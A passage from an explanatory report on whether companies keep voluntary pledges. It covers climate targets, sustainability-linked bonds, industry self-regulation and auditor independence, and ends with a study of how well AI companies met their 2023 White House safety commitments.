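They expect SBTi to become more a way to get many companies started on climate action and less a way to identify the leaders. That might be a good trade for the climate, because Bolton and Kacperczyk found that the heaviest emitters were the least likely to join, and looser rules could bring in more of them. But SBTi's approval would then be weaker evidence that any one company is serious, so the scheme could become more credible as a way to prompt action and less credible as a sign of commitment.

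The end-of-cycle assessment could make up for some of this by showing what each company achieved. It raises *q* in the inequality from the first section, the chance that outsiders learn of a miss. SBTi adds little to *L*, the company's loss when they do, because a company that explains a miss can stay in the program. Most of that loss would have to come from investors, customers, lenders or courts.

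## What happens to a company that misses its own target?

Usually very little happens to a company that misses its own target. Researchers have found almost no penalty for missing a climate target, although announcing a target brings better ratings and press. Companies, courts and industry groups have tried to attach penalties to broken pledges, but most of these have so far been small or easy to avoid.

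### Rewards for announcing, little penalty for missing

Jiang and colleagues looked for four kinds of penalty at the 88 firms that reported missing a 2020 emissions target, and found no significant difference from firms that met theirs. They measured share prices over three days around the release of the CDP data, the firm's sustainability report and any news story about the result. They also checked whether press sentiment worsened, whether rating agencies lowered the firm's environmental scores, and whether shareholders filed more environmental proposals.

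The researchers tested several innocent explanations. Investors might have known about the miss from earlier progress reports, or forgiven firms because the target was ambitious or because of the pandemic. None of these explained the result. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to firms that missed easy targets. With only 88 firms in the sample, the researchers could have overlooked a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a large one.

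Announcing the targets had raised firms' environmental scores at both rating agencies in the study, along with a long-term measure of press sentiment. The press covered 89 firms when they set their targets but only 51 when the results came in.

In the inequality from the first section, a company keeps its pledge when *C* < *B* + *qL*. The reward for announcing isn't included because the company receives it whether or not it keeps the pledge. If *L*, the loss from exposure, is close to zero, a company with no intention of cutting emissions can still gain by promising to. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. This could be because companies noticed they could gain from empty promises, or because the most committed companies set targets first.

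Shareholders may be less easily impressed than rating agencies. The study of 2020 targets found no share price reaction to announcements, but it had usable data for only 90 firms. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used a language model to find 2,417 announcements in news headlines. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, or about $23.5 million for a $10 billion company. They fell further when the company had outside assurance of its emissions data or a long record of publishing it. Companies whose shares fell more went on to make larger cuts in emissions relative to their size.

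Investors therefore seem to recognise a serious pledge and expect it to cost money. If so, some may be relieved when a company abandons one. Companies that miss their targets would then face little pressure from their share prices, even if every investor knew about the miss.

By contrast, research cited by Jiang and colleagues links missing an earnings target to falling share prices, smaller bonuses, chief executives losing their jobs and bad press. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since profits affect shareholders directly. But companies also report earnings on dates known in advance, under common accounting rules, to analysts who are waiting for the figures. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving emissions results a fixed announcement date too, which would at least make a missing result easier to notice.

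### Does the press punish candour?

The press covered only three of the 88 misses, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three companies had explicitly admitted the miss in their sustainability reports, as had 13 others. If admitting a miss had no connection with press coverage, the chance that all three stories would concern those 16 firms would be about 0.5%:

(16 ÷ 88) × (15 ÷ 87) × (14 ÷ 86) ≈ 0.005

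Journalists therefore seem to learn about misses mostly from the companies themselves. Size may also matter, because all three firms are large and large firms get more coverage whatever they publish.

There is much less evidence that the coverage did any harm. Over the 12 trading days around the stories, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2%, after adjusting for market movements. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. But if a share typically moves 1.5% a day relative to the market, it typically moves about 5% over 12 days, so share price falls of this size are common without any news about emissions. With only two companies, we can't tell whether the stories caused the falls.

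The other 13 firms that openly admitted a miss received no coverage, so companies were usually not punished for their honesty. Even so, a company runs less risk by saying nothing than by admitting a miss. Outsiders could change this by checking every expired target, including those that companies have stopped mentioning.

### Bonds that cost more after a miss

Some companies sell sustainability-linked bonds, in which they promise investors that they will meet a target by a set date. They can spend the money they raise on anything, but if they miss the target, the bond's interest rate usually rises. This increase is called a step-up.

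Suppose Alder Foods, the invented company from earlier, borrows $200 million for seven years. The bond tests its emissions target after five years, and a miss adds 25 basis points, or 0.25 percentage points, to the interest rate for the remaining two:

Penalty: $200 million × 0.25% × 2 years = $1 million

Investors may also accept a lower interest rate at the start because they value the pledge. If they accept 10 basis points less, Alder saves:

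Saving: $200 million × 0.10% × 7 years = $1.4 million

Alder would then be $400,000 better off than with an ordinary bond even if it missed the target. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* cites research that found such savings often exceed the penalties.

Suppose that meeting the target would cost Alder $3 million more than it saves. Meeting it would be worthwhile only if the step-up were at least 75 basis points, because $3 million ÷ ($200 million × 2 years) is 0.75%. If the bond tested the target after two years instead of five, Alder would pay the higher rate for five years, and 30 basis points would be enough. The test date matters about as much as the size of the step-up. Global Trading's *ESG benefits fall short of investors' expectations* cites the rating agency Fitch's observation that test dates can fall so close to the end of a bond that the higher rate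 applies to only a few payments.

Real penalties are mostly small. *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (De Witte, 2026) reports that step-ups, the interest rate increases triggered by a missed target, cluster at 25 basis points, and that companies can repay some bonds before the test date. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq) found a median step-up of only 10 basis points across 561 bonds, partly because at least a quarter of them had none.

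Long and colleagues also found that bonds with a step-up had lower borrowing costs than similar bonds without one, but that the size of the step-up made no consistent difference. A company can therefore get the full discount with a token penalty. This result isn't settled. Long and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Berrada and others in which investors rewarded larger penalties.

### What happened when Enel missed

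The Italian power company Enel is the largest issuer of these bonds. It promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour generated in 2023, but emitted 160. IEEFA's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025), a report from an energy finance think tank, attributes the miss mainly to burning more coal than expected. The extra interest follows from figures in Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* and, for the credit line, BNN Bloomberg (2024):

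| Enel's debt | Step-up | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| €5.75 billion of euro bonds | 25 basis points | About €14.4 million |
| $4.75 billion of dollar bonds | 25 basis points | About $11.9 million |
| €13.5 billion credit line | 5 basis points | At most about €6.8 million |

The bonds account for about $27 million a year, which matches the estimate in Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. That is less than 1% of the €3.2 billion Enel invested in renewable power in 2024.

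Enel's emissions then fell to 101 grams in 2024, as the company burned 78% less coal. The higher interest rate is unlikely to explain much of this drop, because the increase was small and Enel had to pay it whether or not its emissions later fell. The company was also already closing its coal plants.

The contract did make the result much harder to hide. Enel had to tell investors that it had missed, and they had a financial reason to check. On the day of the announcement, one of the affected bonds outperformed a similar Enel bond that wasn't tied to the target, because its holders would now receive more interest. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos* that Barclays has since pointed to opportunities for investors to profit when companies miss their targets. Such investors have good reason to expose a miss, but they won't necessarily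 push a company to meet its target.

Even a contract does not guarantee timely reporting. In a sample of just over 800 bonds, Long and colleagues recorded 419 cases of a bond's issuer missing a required progress report for the first time. Investors showed little consistent reaction.

### Are the targets in these bonds too easy?

A penalty is harmless if the company has chosen a target it can hardly miss. The non-profit Climate Bonds Initiative found that over 80% of 768 sustainability-linked bonds did not align with global climate goals, according to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*. By 2024, Enel had already beaten its 2027 target of 115 grams per kilowatt-hour, though its 2030 target of 72 grams is much more demanding.

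But companies do miss these targets. Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* reports recent misses by Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, analysed 17 bonds in 2024 and found that four had missed their targets. Its head of research argues that some failures are a healthy sign, because a target is useful only if the company could plausibly miss it.

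Four out of 17 is 24%, close to the estimated 28% miss rate for the 2020 climate targets. This doesn't suggest that penalties help, but with so few bonds the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Long and colleagues found that issuers were behind in 58% of the cases where their progress reports stated their position, but the asset manager PIMCO told Sustainable Investor that most bonds with a 2025 test date were on track. The two findings cover different bonds, and a company that is behind one year can still catch up.

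Better evidence should be available soon. Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025) counted more than 250 bonds with deadlines in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2024.

Companies seem to be avoiding these bonds because they risk missing the targets. De Witte reports that issuance in the EU has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2021. In the first quarter of 2026, European companies and governments issued €0.52 billion, almost 90% less than a year earlier, according to AFME's *ESG Finance Report* (2026). IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicts that the remaining issuers will set "more realistic ambitions" after the recent misses. Some of the decline reflects investors' doubts about weak targets, but it also fits the earlier argument that penalties make companies promise less.

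The European Commission must report by 21 December 2026 on whether to regulate the bonds. De Witte thinks the case for an official EU label is weak for now, partly because its fixed costs would fall hardest on smaller companies.

### Bonuses tied to sustainability goals

Unlike a bond, which penalises the company, a bonus affects the people who run it. The larger study by Jiang and colleagues found that companies that tied executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals were more likely to announce emissions targets and to cut emissions afterwards. Among companies whose share price fell on the announcement, only those with such pay went on to cut emissions significantly relative to their size. This may show that bonuses help executives resist pressure from investors, but a board that already cares about emissions is also more likely to introduce the bonus. The earlier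 study by Ioannou and colleagues also found signs that financial incentives can weaken the benefit of a difficult target.

Executives rarely seem to lose these bonuses entirely. The law professors Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett examined the 2023 pay disclosures of S&P 500 companies. Among those that gave results, about 2% missed all their ESG goals, while 22% missed all their financial goals. The comparison is imperfect, because a company with many small ESG goals is unlikely to miss every one. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the ESG goals were easier or that boards scored them more generously.

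Many of these goals are also hard for outsiders to check. A board can decide that an executive has "shown leadership" on sustainability without publishing a figure, so the company is again grading itself. A bonus tied to independently assured emissions, measured against a fixed baseline, would be much better evidence of commitment.

### When a climate claim breaks the law

Missing a voluntary target is not usually illegal. Courts can, however, penalise a company for misleading people about what it is doing.

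In March 2024, a court in Amsterdam ruled that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the airline KLM were misleading. Some were too vague, and others overstated how much sustainable fuel or tree planting could reduce the harm from flying. KLM had already stopped using the claims. The court did not fine KLM or order a correction.

In October 2025, a Paris court went further and found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 and its role in the energy transition while it continued to expand oil and gas production. The court ordered the company to remove the claims and pay €8,000 to each of three campaign groups. TotalEnergies earned more than $15 billion in 2024, so the publicity and the legal precedent mattered far more than the money.

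Both courts asked whether the claims gave consumers a fair picture at the time, without waiting to see whether the company would meet a target. The law is therefore useful against a pledge that a company's current plans contradict, but of little use against a company that made an honest promise and later gave up. A company can also reduce its legal risk by saying less, which leaves outsiders with less to check.

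The EU's 2024 directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, which member states must apply from 27 September 2026, is more specific about promises. A company that advertises future environmental performance to consumers needs clear, public and verifiable commitments and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable, dated targets. An independent expert must regularly check its progress and make the findings available to consumers. The directive also bans claims that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact because the company bought offsets.

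The potential fines are much larger than a typical step-up. When authorities in several member states pursue a widespread breach together, EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If Alder made all of its $1.5 billion revenue there, it could be fined $60 million, compared with $1 million in extra interest on its bond. But the fine would be for misleading consumers, not for missing the target. The rules cover only claims made to consumers, so a company could leave a target out of its advertising and still announce it to investors.

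The EU had also planned a stricter law that would have required companies to have environmental claims checked before using them. Talks broke off in June 2025 after the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

### A joint pledge without sanctions

Companies can also make a pledge together and police one another. The chemical industry tried this with Responsible Care, which the main US trade association launched in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after several disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people.

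Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. A board member said the approach was gentle and had no force behind it. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

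*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the results using toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. It covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Companies with worse emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. This slower improvement disappeared when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so progress that was happening anyway could easily have been credited to the programme.

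Even so, membership seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began. Members benefited from looking responsible as a group, much as companies benefit from announcing a climate target.

The programme may have done better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* and found that membership reduced accidents. An accident can shut a plant and injure its workers, so companies had strong reasons of their own to use what they learned from other members.

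From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Two studies found little sign that this fixed one of the program's main weaknesses. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. One likely reason is that the auditors mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, so a company could pass without cutting its pollution.

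King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's self-regulation body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute oversaw far fewer companies and had the backing of a government regulator. Twice it passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders, although they stress that Responsible Care is a single case.

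### When members can simply leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had clearer goals than Responsible Care. Banks launched it in April 2021 with support from the United Nations, and more than 140 eventually joined. Members, who could leave at any time, promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, set targets for 2030 or sooner, and report on them every year.

Membership became a political liability in the United States, where Republican officials accused the alliance of coordinating a boycott of fossil fuel companies. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five largest US banks had followed by early January. In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their targets with 1.5°C of warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway. In October 2025, the members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation and keep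 its guidance available for any bank to use.

Leaving the alliance did not automatically cancel a bank's own pledges, and several departing banks said they would keep theirs. Wells Fargo dropped its targets for financed emissions about two months after it left. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that leading banks have since weakened or withdrawn their commitments. The end of the alliance may have made this easier, but the political pressure that drove banks out would also have pushed them to weaken their targets.

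Harsher penalties could not have solved the alliance's problem. A voluntary group can't impose a penalty larger than the value of membership, because a member facing one will leave. Once membership became a burden for the US banks, the alliance had nothing left to threaten them with. A nuclear plant's owner could also leave its industry's institute, but would still have to answer to the regulator.

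## How reliable are the outsiders who check pledges?

A penalty for missing a pledge works only if someone outside the company learns of the miss. Two kinds of outsiders check pledges. Trackers score what companies publish. Auditors can see internal records, but the company they are checking usually chooses and pays them.

Trackers are useful for judging how well a pledge is designed, but much less useful for judging whether the company is keeping it. Auditors can be very unreliable when the company they audit pays them. In an experiment in India, such auditors falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors cut these false reports by about 80%.

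### Eight minimum criteria

The Net Zero Tracker, whose database supplied the six quiet revisions described earlier, covers more than 4,000 countries, regions, cities and companies. Hundreds of volunteers, helped by software that collects web pages, search public documents and record the features of each target. Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, used this data to test 1,245 listed companies with net-zero or similar targets against eight minimum criteria:

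1. The company has formally adopted the target.
2. The target year is 2050 or earlier.
3. There is an interim target.
4. A published plan explains how the company will meet both the interim and the final target.
5. The company reports every year on its actions and results.
6. It says whether, and under what conditions, it will use carbon credits.
7. The target covers all greenhouse gases.
8. The target covers scopes 1, 2 and 3.

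Only 90 companies, or 7%, met all eight criteria. That figure may make companies look worse than they are, because a company that meets seven criteria fails just like one that meets none. If every company had a 72% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances were independent, only about 7% would meet all eight (0.72⁸ ≈ 0.07). In practice, companies do fairly well on the first five criteria; for example, 69% have a published plan. They mostly fall short on the last three, since many targets cover only carbon dioxide or only part of the value chain, and companies often don't explain how they will use credits.

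The share that met all eight was 5% a year earlier. Some changes in the tracker's figures come from better searching rather than better pledges. The number of Chinese companies with net-zero targets rose from 48 to 60 in a year, but the tracker had also become better at finding non-English documents.

The total number of targets can also hide a shift to later deadlines. In a closer look at the 30 largest food and agriculture companies, Straub and colleagues counted 104 climate targets in January 2025 and 106 in July. Over those months, the companies dropped 20 targets due before 2035 and added only six due that early. Most of their new targets were for 2040 or later. Some of the dropped targets may have been unrealistic.

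### A closer reading of fewer companies

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor covers far fewer companies in more depth, with 20 to 25 large multinationals in each edition. NewClimate Institute produces it with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. The researchers give each company one rating for transparency (whether it publishes enough for outsiders to judge its strategy) and another for integrity (how good the strategy is).

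In *Corporate Climate Responsibility*, Day, Hans and colleagues (2025) rate companies on their emissions data, their targets, the main changes their sector needs to make (such as switching from petrol to electric cars), and what they do about the emissions that remain. They also convert each target into a cut in emissions across the whole value chain since 2019, without counting offsets. If a company promised to halve its scope 1 and 2 emissions, but these made up only 10% of its total, the researchers would treat this as a 5% cut in total emissions.

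NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) examined 20 companies in detailed sector studies and found that none had a strategy of "reasonable" or "high" integrity. "Reasonable" is only the midpoint of the scale, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). H&M, Stellantis and Apple came closest, with "moderate" ratings. No company has received an overall rating of "high" in the monitor's four editions, which cover 55 companies (NewClimate Institute, *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor*, 2026).

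We can't tell from the ratings alone whether every large company has a flawed strategy or the standard is too strict. Day and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares the views behind their method. For example, they give full marks for electricity purchases only if a company matches them to its use around the clock, an approach that divided academics and non-profit groups in the GHG Protocol's consultation.

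The Monitor and the Net Zero Tracker are not fully independent of each other either. NewClimate Institute helps run both, and Straub and Smit worked on both. If both projects criticise the same company, that is weaker evidence than the same criticism from two unrelated groups.

### One company, two scores

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), whose research centre is at the London School of Economics (LSE), assesses companies for investors. It also uses only public information, and companies cannot opt out. LSE's *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?* (2026) describes its two assessments and the 2025 results:

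| | Management Quality | Carbon Performance |
|---|---|---|
| What TPI assesses | Governance, disclosure and climate practices | Whether emissions targets fit a 1.5°C or "below 2°C" pathway |
| Companies | 2,000 high emitters | More than 550 in 12 sectors |
| Main result | Most are at level 3 out of 5 | By 2050, 30% fit the 1.5°C pathway and 56% fit neither |

Companies at level 3 have a climate policy and an emissions target and disclose their scope 1 and 2 emissions. Few companies go much further than this. According to Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025), more than 95% of companies have a policy commitment to act on climate, but only 2% have disclosed plans to move capital away from high-carbon assets or align their spending with their long-term goals.

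Despite its name, Carbon Performance rates companies on what they promise to do. The share of companies that fit the 1.5°C pathway by 2050 has risen from 9% to 30% since 2020, but a company can join that group by announcing a stricter 2050 target before it has cut any emissions. About three-quarters of companies fit neither pathway in 2027–28 or in 2035, when their promises would start to cost them money.

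Oil and gas companies tend to score well on management, partly because regulators make them disclose a lot. They rarely score well on targets, because many leave out the emissions from burning the fuel they sell. An investor who saw only the management score would get a much better impression of these companies than one who saw only the target score.

### What trackers can't see

Straub and colleagues assess how common and robust targets are, but not whether companies are carrying them out. The Monitor goes further, comparing five years of emissions with what a 1.5°C pathway would require. In 2025, it also began to assess progress on the changes each sector needs. But it still relies on what companies publish, and it reports that missing data often made progress hard to judge.

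Companies that are good at writing reports have an advantage when outsiders check pledges. They can score well by publishing a detailed plan, even if they never fund it. A company that replaces its boilers without mentioning it gets no credit. Even a well-designed pledge can fail, as Walmart's 35% target did.

Trackers also have limited time, so a scheme that covers more companies usually has to check each one less thoroughly or less often. *Assessing and validating corporate low-carbon transition strategies* compared ten schemes, including SBTi and TPI, that assess or validate companies' climate strategies. It found large differences in what the schemes cover, how deeply they examine it and how they weight the parts. None offered complete, detailed and up-to-date assessments of more than 1,000 companies.

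### Why checkers disagree about Shein

SBTi validated the fashion company Shein's 2030 and 2050 targets in May 2025. But NewClimate Institute points out that the 2030 target allows Shein to more than double its emissions from their 2021 level.

Both assessments can be correct if a company sets its baseline after a period of rapid growth. Suppose a company's emissions triple from 100,000 to 300,000 tonnes, and it then promises a 30% cut. Meeting the target would be a substantial cut from the baseline, but the company would still emit 210,000 tonnes, more than twice as much as before it grew.

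SBTi checks a company's target, while NewClimate Institute also considers how the company plans to meet it. H&M has promised that its whole supply chain will use 100% renewable electricity by 2030. Shein has made that promise only for its own operations, although its value chain produces 95% of its emissions. *Setting SBTi targets is good but far from sufficient* (Bioy, 2025) reports that, of the 9,500 companies covered by the ratings firm Morningstar Sustainalytics, none of those with SBTi targets had a transition plan that the firm considered aligned with 1.5°C. They still tended to be better prepared than companies with no targets.

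Some disagreements are about timing. When the Monitor criticised several validated targets in 2023, SBTi replied that the two assessments differed partly because the Monitor had judged old targets by newer, stricter criteria. This is a fair defence of SBTi's original decisions, but an investor deciding whether a target is good enough now would want to use current criteria.

An outsider can learn more from a scheme's answers to individual questions than from its overall grade. Schemes should agree on whether a target covers scope 3 emissions, since that is usually a matter of fact, but they will often disagree on how much it matters, which is a judgement.

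### What an assurance firm checks

Auditors can see records that trackers can't, such as fuel bills, meter readings and the spreadsheets behind a company's totals. In sustainability assurance, an outside firm reviews a company's emissions data, methods, internal controls and calculations against reporting rules. According to Tonello, about 7 in 10 S&P 500 companies had assurance for their scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024, and more than half had it for scope 3.

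How much an outside firm checks depends on the level of assurance. For limited assurance, the firm mostly asks questions and looks for odd-looking figures, then concludes that it found no sign of a serious error. For reasonable assurance, it tests more of the evidence and states that the figures are right in all important respects.

As Walmart's miss showed, neither level means that a company is on track to meet its target. An assurance firm could approve all four of Alder Foods' measures because Alder calculated them correctly, even though only two showed the company meeting its target. Unless Alder asked, the firm would have no reason to say which measure the original pledge referred to.

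Trackers mostly examine the design of a pledge, and assurance firms examine the data, so often nobody compares the original promise with the final result. Jiang and colleagues therefore had to make that comparison themselves for the 2020 climate targets. SBTi's new end-of-cycle assessment should close part of this gap for its members, but it will rely on assurance firms that the companies hire.

A firm that is too strict with a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor. As evidence, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

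### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues studied the same conflict in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed certification, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

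But some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

Working with the regulator, the researchers tested a new system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half the plants in the new system, which had four parts:

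1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
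4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

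Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
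| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reporting by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations when the plant was not choosing and paying them. So the drop can't be explained by more honest auditors choosing to join the new system.

Better auditing did not get more plants to file audit reports. In each year, roughly three in ten plants in both groups filed none, about the same as the share of companies whose 2020 climate targets disappeared. The researchers saw signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were less likely to file.

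### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before and their other samples were also far above average.

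The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. This makes sense because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

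In the inequality from the first section, the new system raised *q*, the chance that outsiders would learn of a violation. Plants responded where *L*, the loss from being found out, was also large. For most voluntary climate targets, *L* is close to zero. With better audits, outsiders would learn more about how those pledges turned out, but companies might be little more likely to keep them.

### Would it work for other audits?

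The researchers introduced the parts of the system together, so they can't say for certain how much each one contributed. There is some evidence about the separate parts, and some would be easier to copy than others:

| Part of the system | Evidence that it helped by itself | Use in other audits |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, because it was never tested alone | Needs a body with the power to assign auditors |
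| Fixed central payment | None, and higher pay alone would probably have changed little | Needs someone to collect the money |
| Back-checks | Tentative: auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants after a recent back-check | Needs something that a second person can measure again |
| Bonus for accuracy | Fairly good: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began | Needs back-checks to show who was accurate |

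The lesson probably applies widely, because auditors have a reason to please whoever controls their next contract. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

The 29% figure applies only to Gujarat, where auditors competed heavily on price. A large accounting firm has more reputation to lose, so its assurance of an S&P 500 company's emissions is probably more reliable. But Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, reporting has not stayed reliable without oversight, even in markets with only a few large firms.

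Random assignment may also need changes for complicated companies. An auditor can measure a plant's waste water in a day but may need months to understand a multinational's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such companies for more than a year at a time. The experiment lasted only two years, so it is unclear whether the benefits would continue. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

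Back-checks would be hardest to copy where the auditor has to make a judgement. Two honest experts could disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, even though they should get similar results when measuring the same chimney. A second auditor could still check facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test and what the result was. Checking only that the company has a testing procedure would repeat the weakness of Responsible Care's certification.

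Plants in Gujarat had no choice about being audited, so a regulator could impose the new system on them. For voluntary pledges, the nearest equivalent would be for a body such as SBTi to collect a fee from its members and appoint the assurance firms itself. Companies that wanted a more lenient auditor could still leave, as the banks left their alliance, but outsiders would be able to see that they had left.

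## How well have AI companies kept their earlier safety pledges?

AI companies have done fairly well at publishing the safety documents they promised, but much less well at sticking to them. When researchers scored 16 companies on their pledges to the White House, the average company could show that it had done about half of what it promised. Ten of the 16 organisations that first promised to publish a safety framework have done so. The leading developers have since weakened many of the commitments in those frameworks, often without clearly announcing it.

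### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, but nobody was responsible for monitoring the results.

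*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. For example, the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws became two indicators: whether the company ran bounties or contests, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered its AI systems. The researchers used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company on every indicator, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

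The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Results also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence that it had done what it promised. A company could therefore have kept a promise without getting credit for it. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof.

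This matters most for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A zero could mean poor security, or just that a company didn't want to describe its defences to thieves. Some of the 16 companies also develop few or no models, so they had little to protect. But companies can't blame every zero on the need for secrecy, because for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company published enough to pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two.

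Other scores were probably too generous. Eight companies got full marks for labelling audio and images even though they made no models that produce either. Leaving out those points would lower the overall average to about 50%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also had to take the companies' descriptions of their own work at face value.

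The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem makes it hard to measure the effect of validated climate targets.

The scores are almost two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the scoring. Five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, so they might score higher today. The security of model weights remains hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that works on AI risk, leaves out companies' spending on protecting them because companies rarely disclose it.

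### The Seoul commitments

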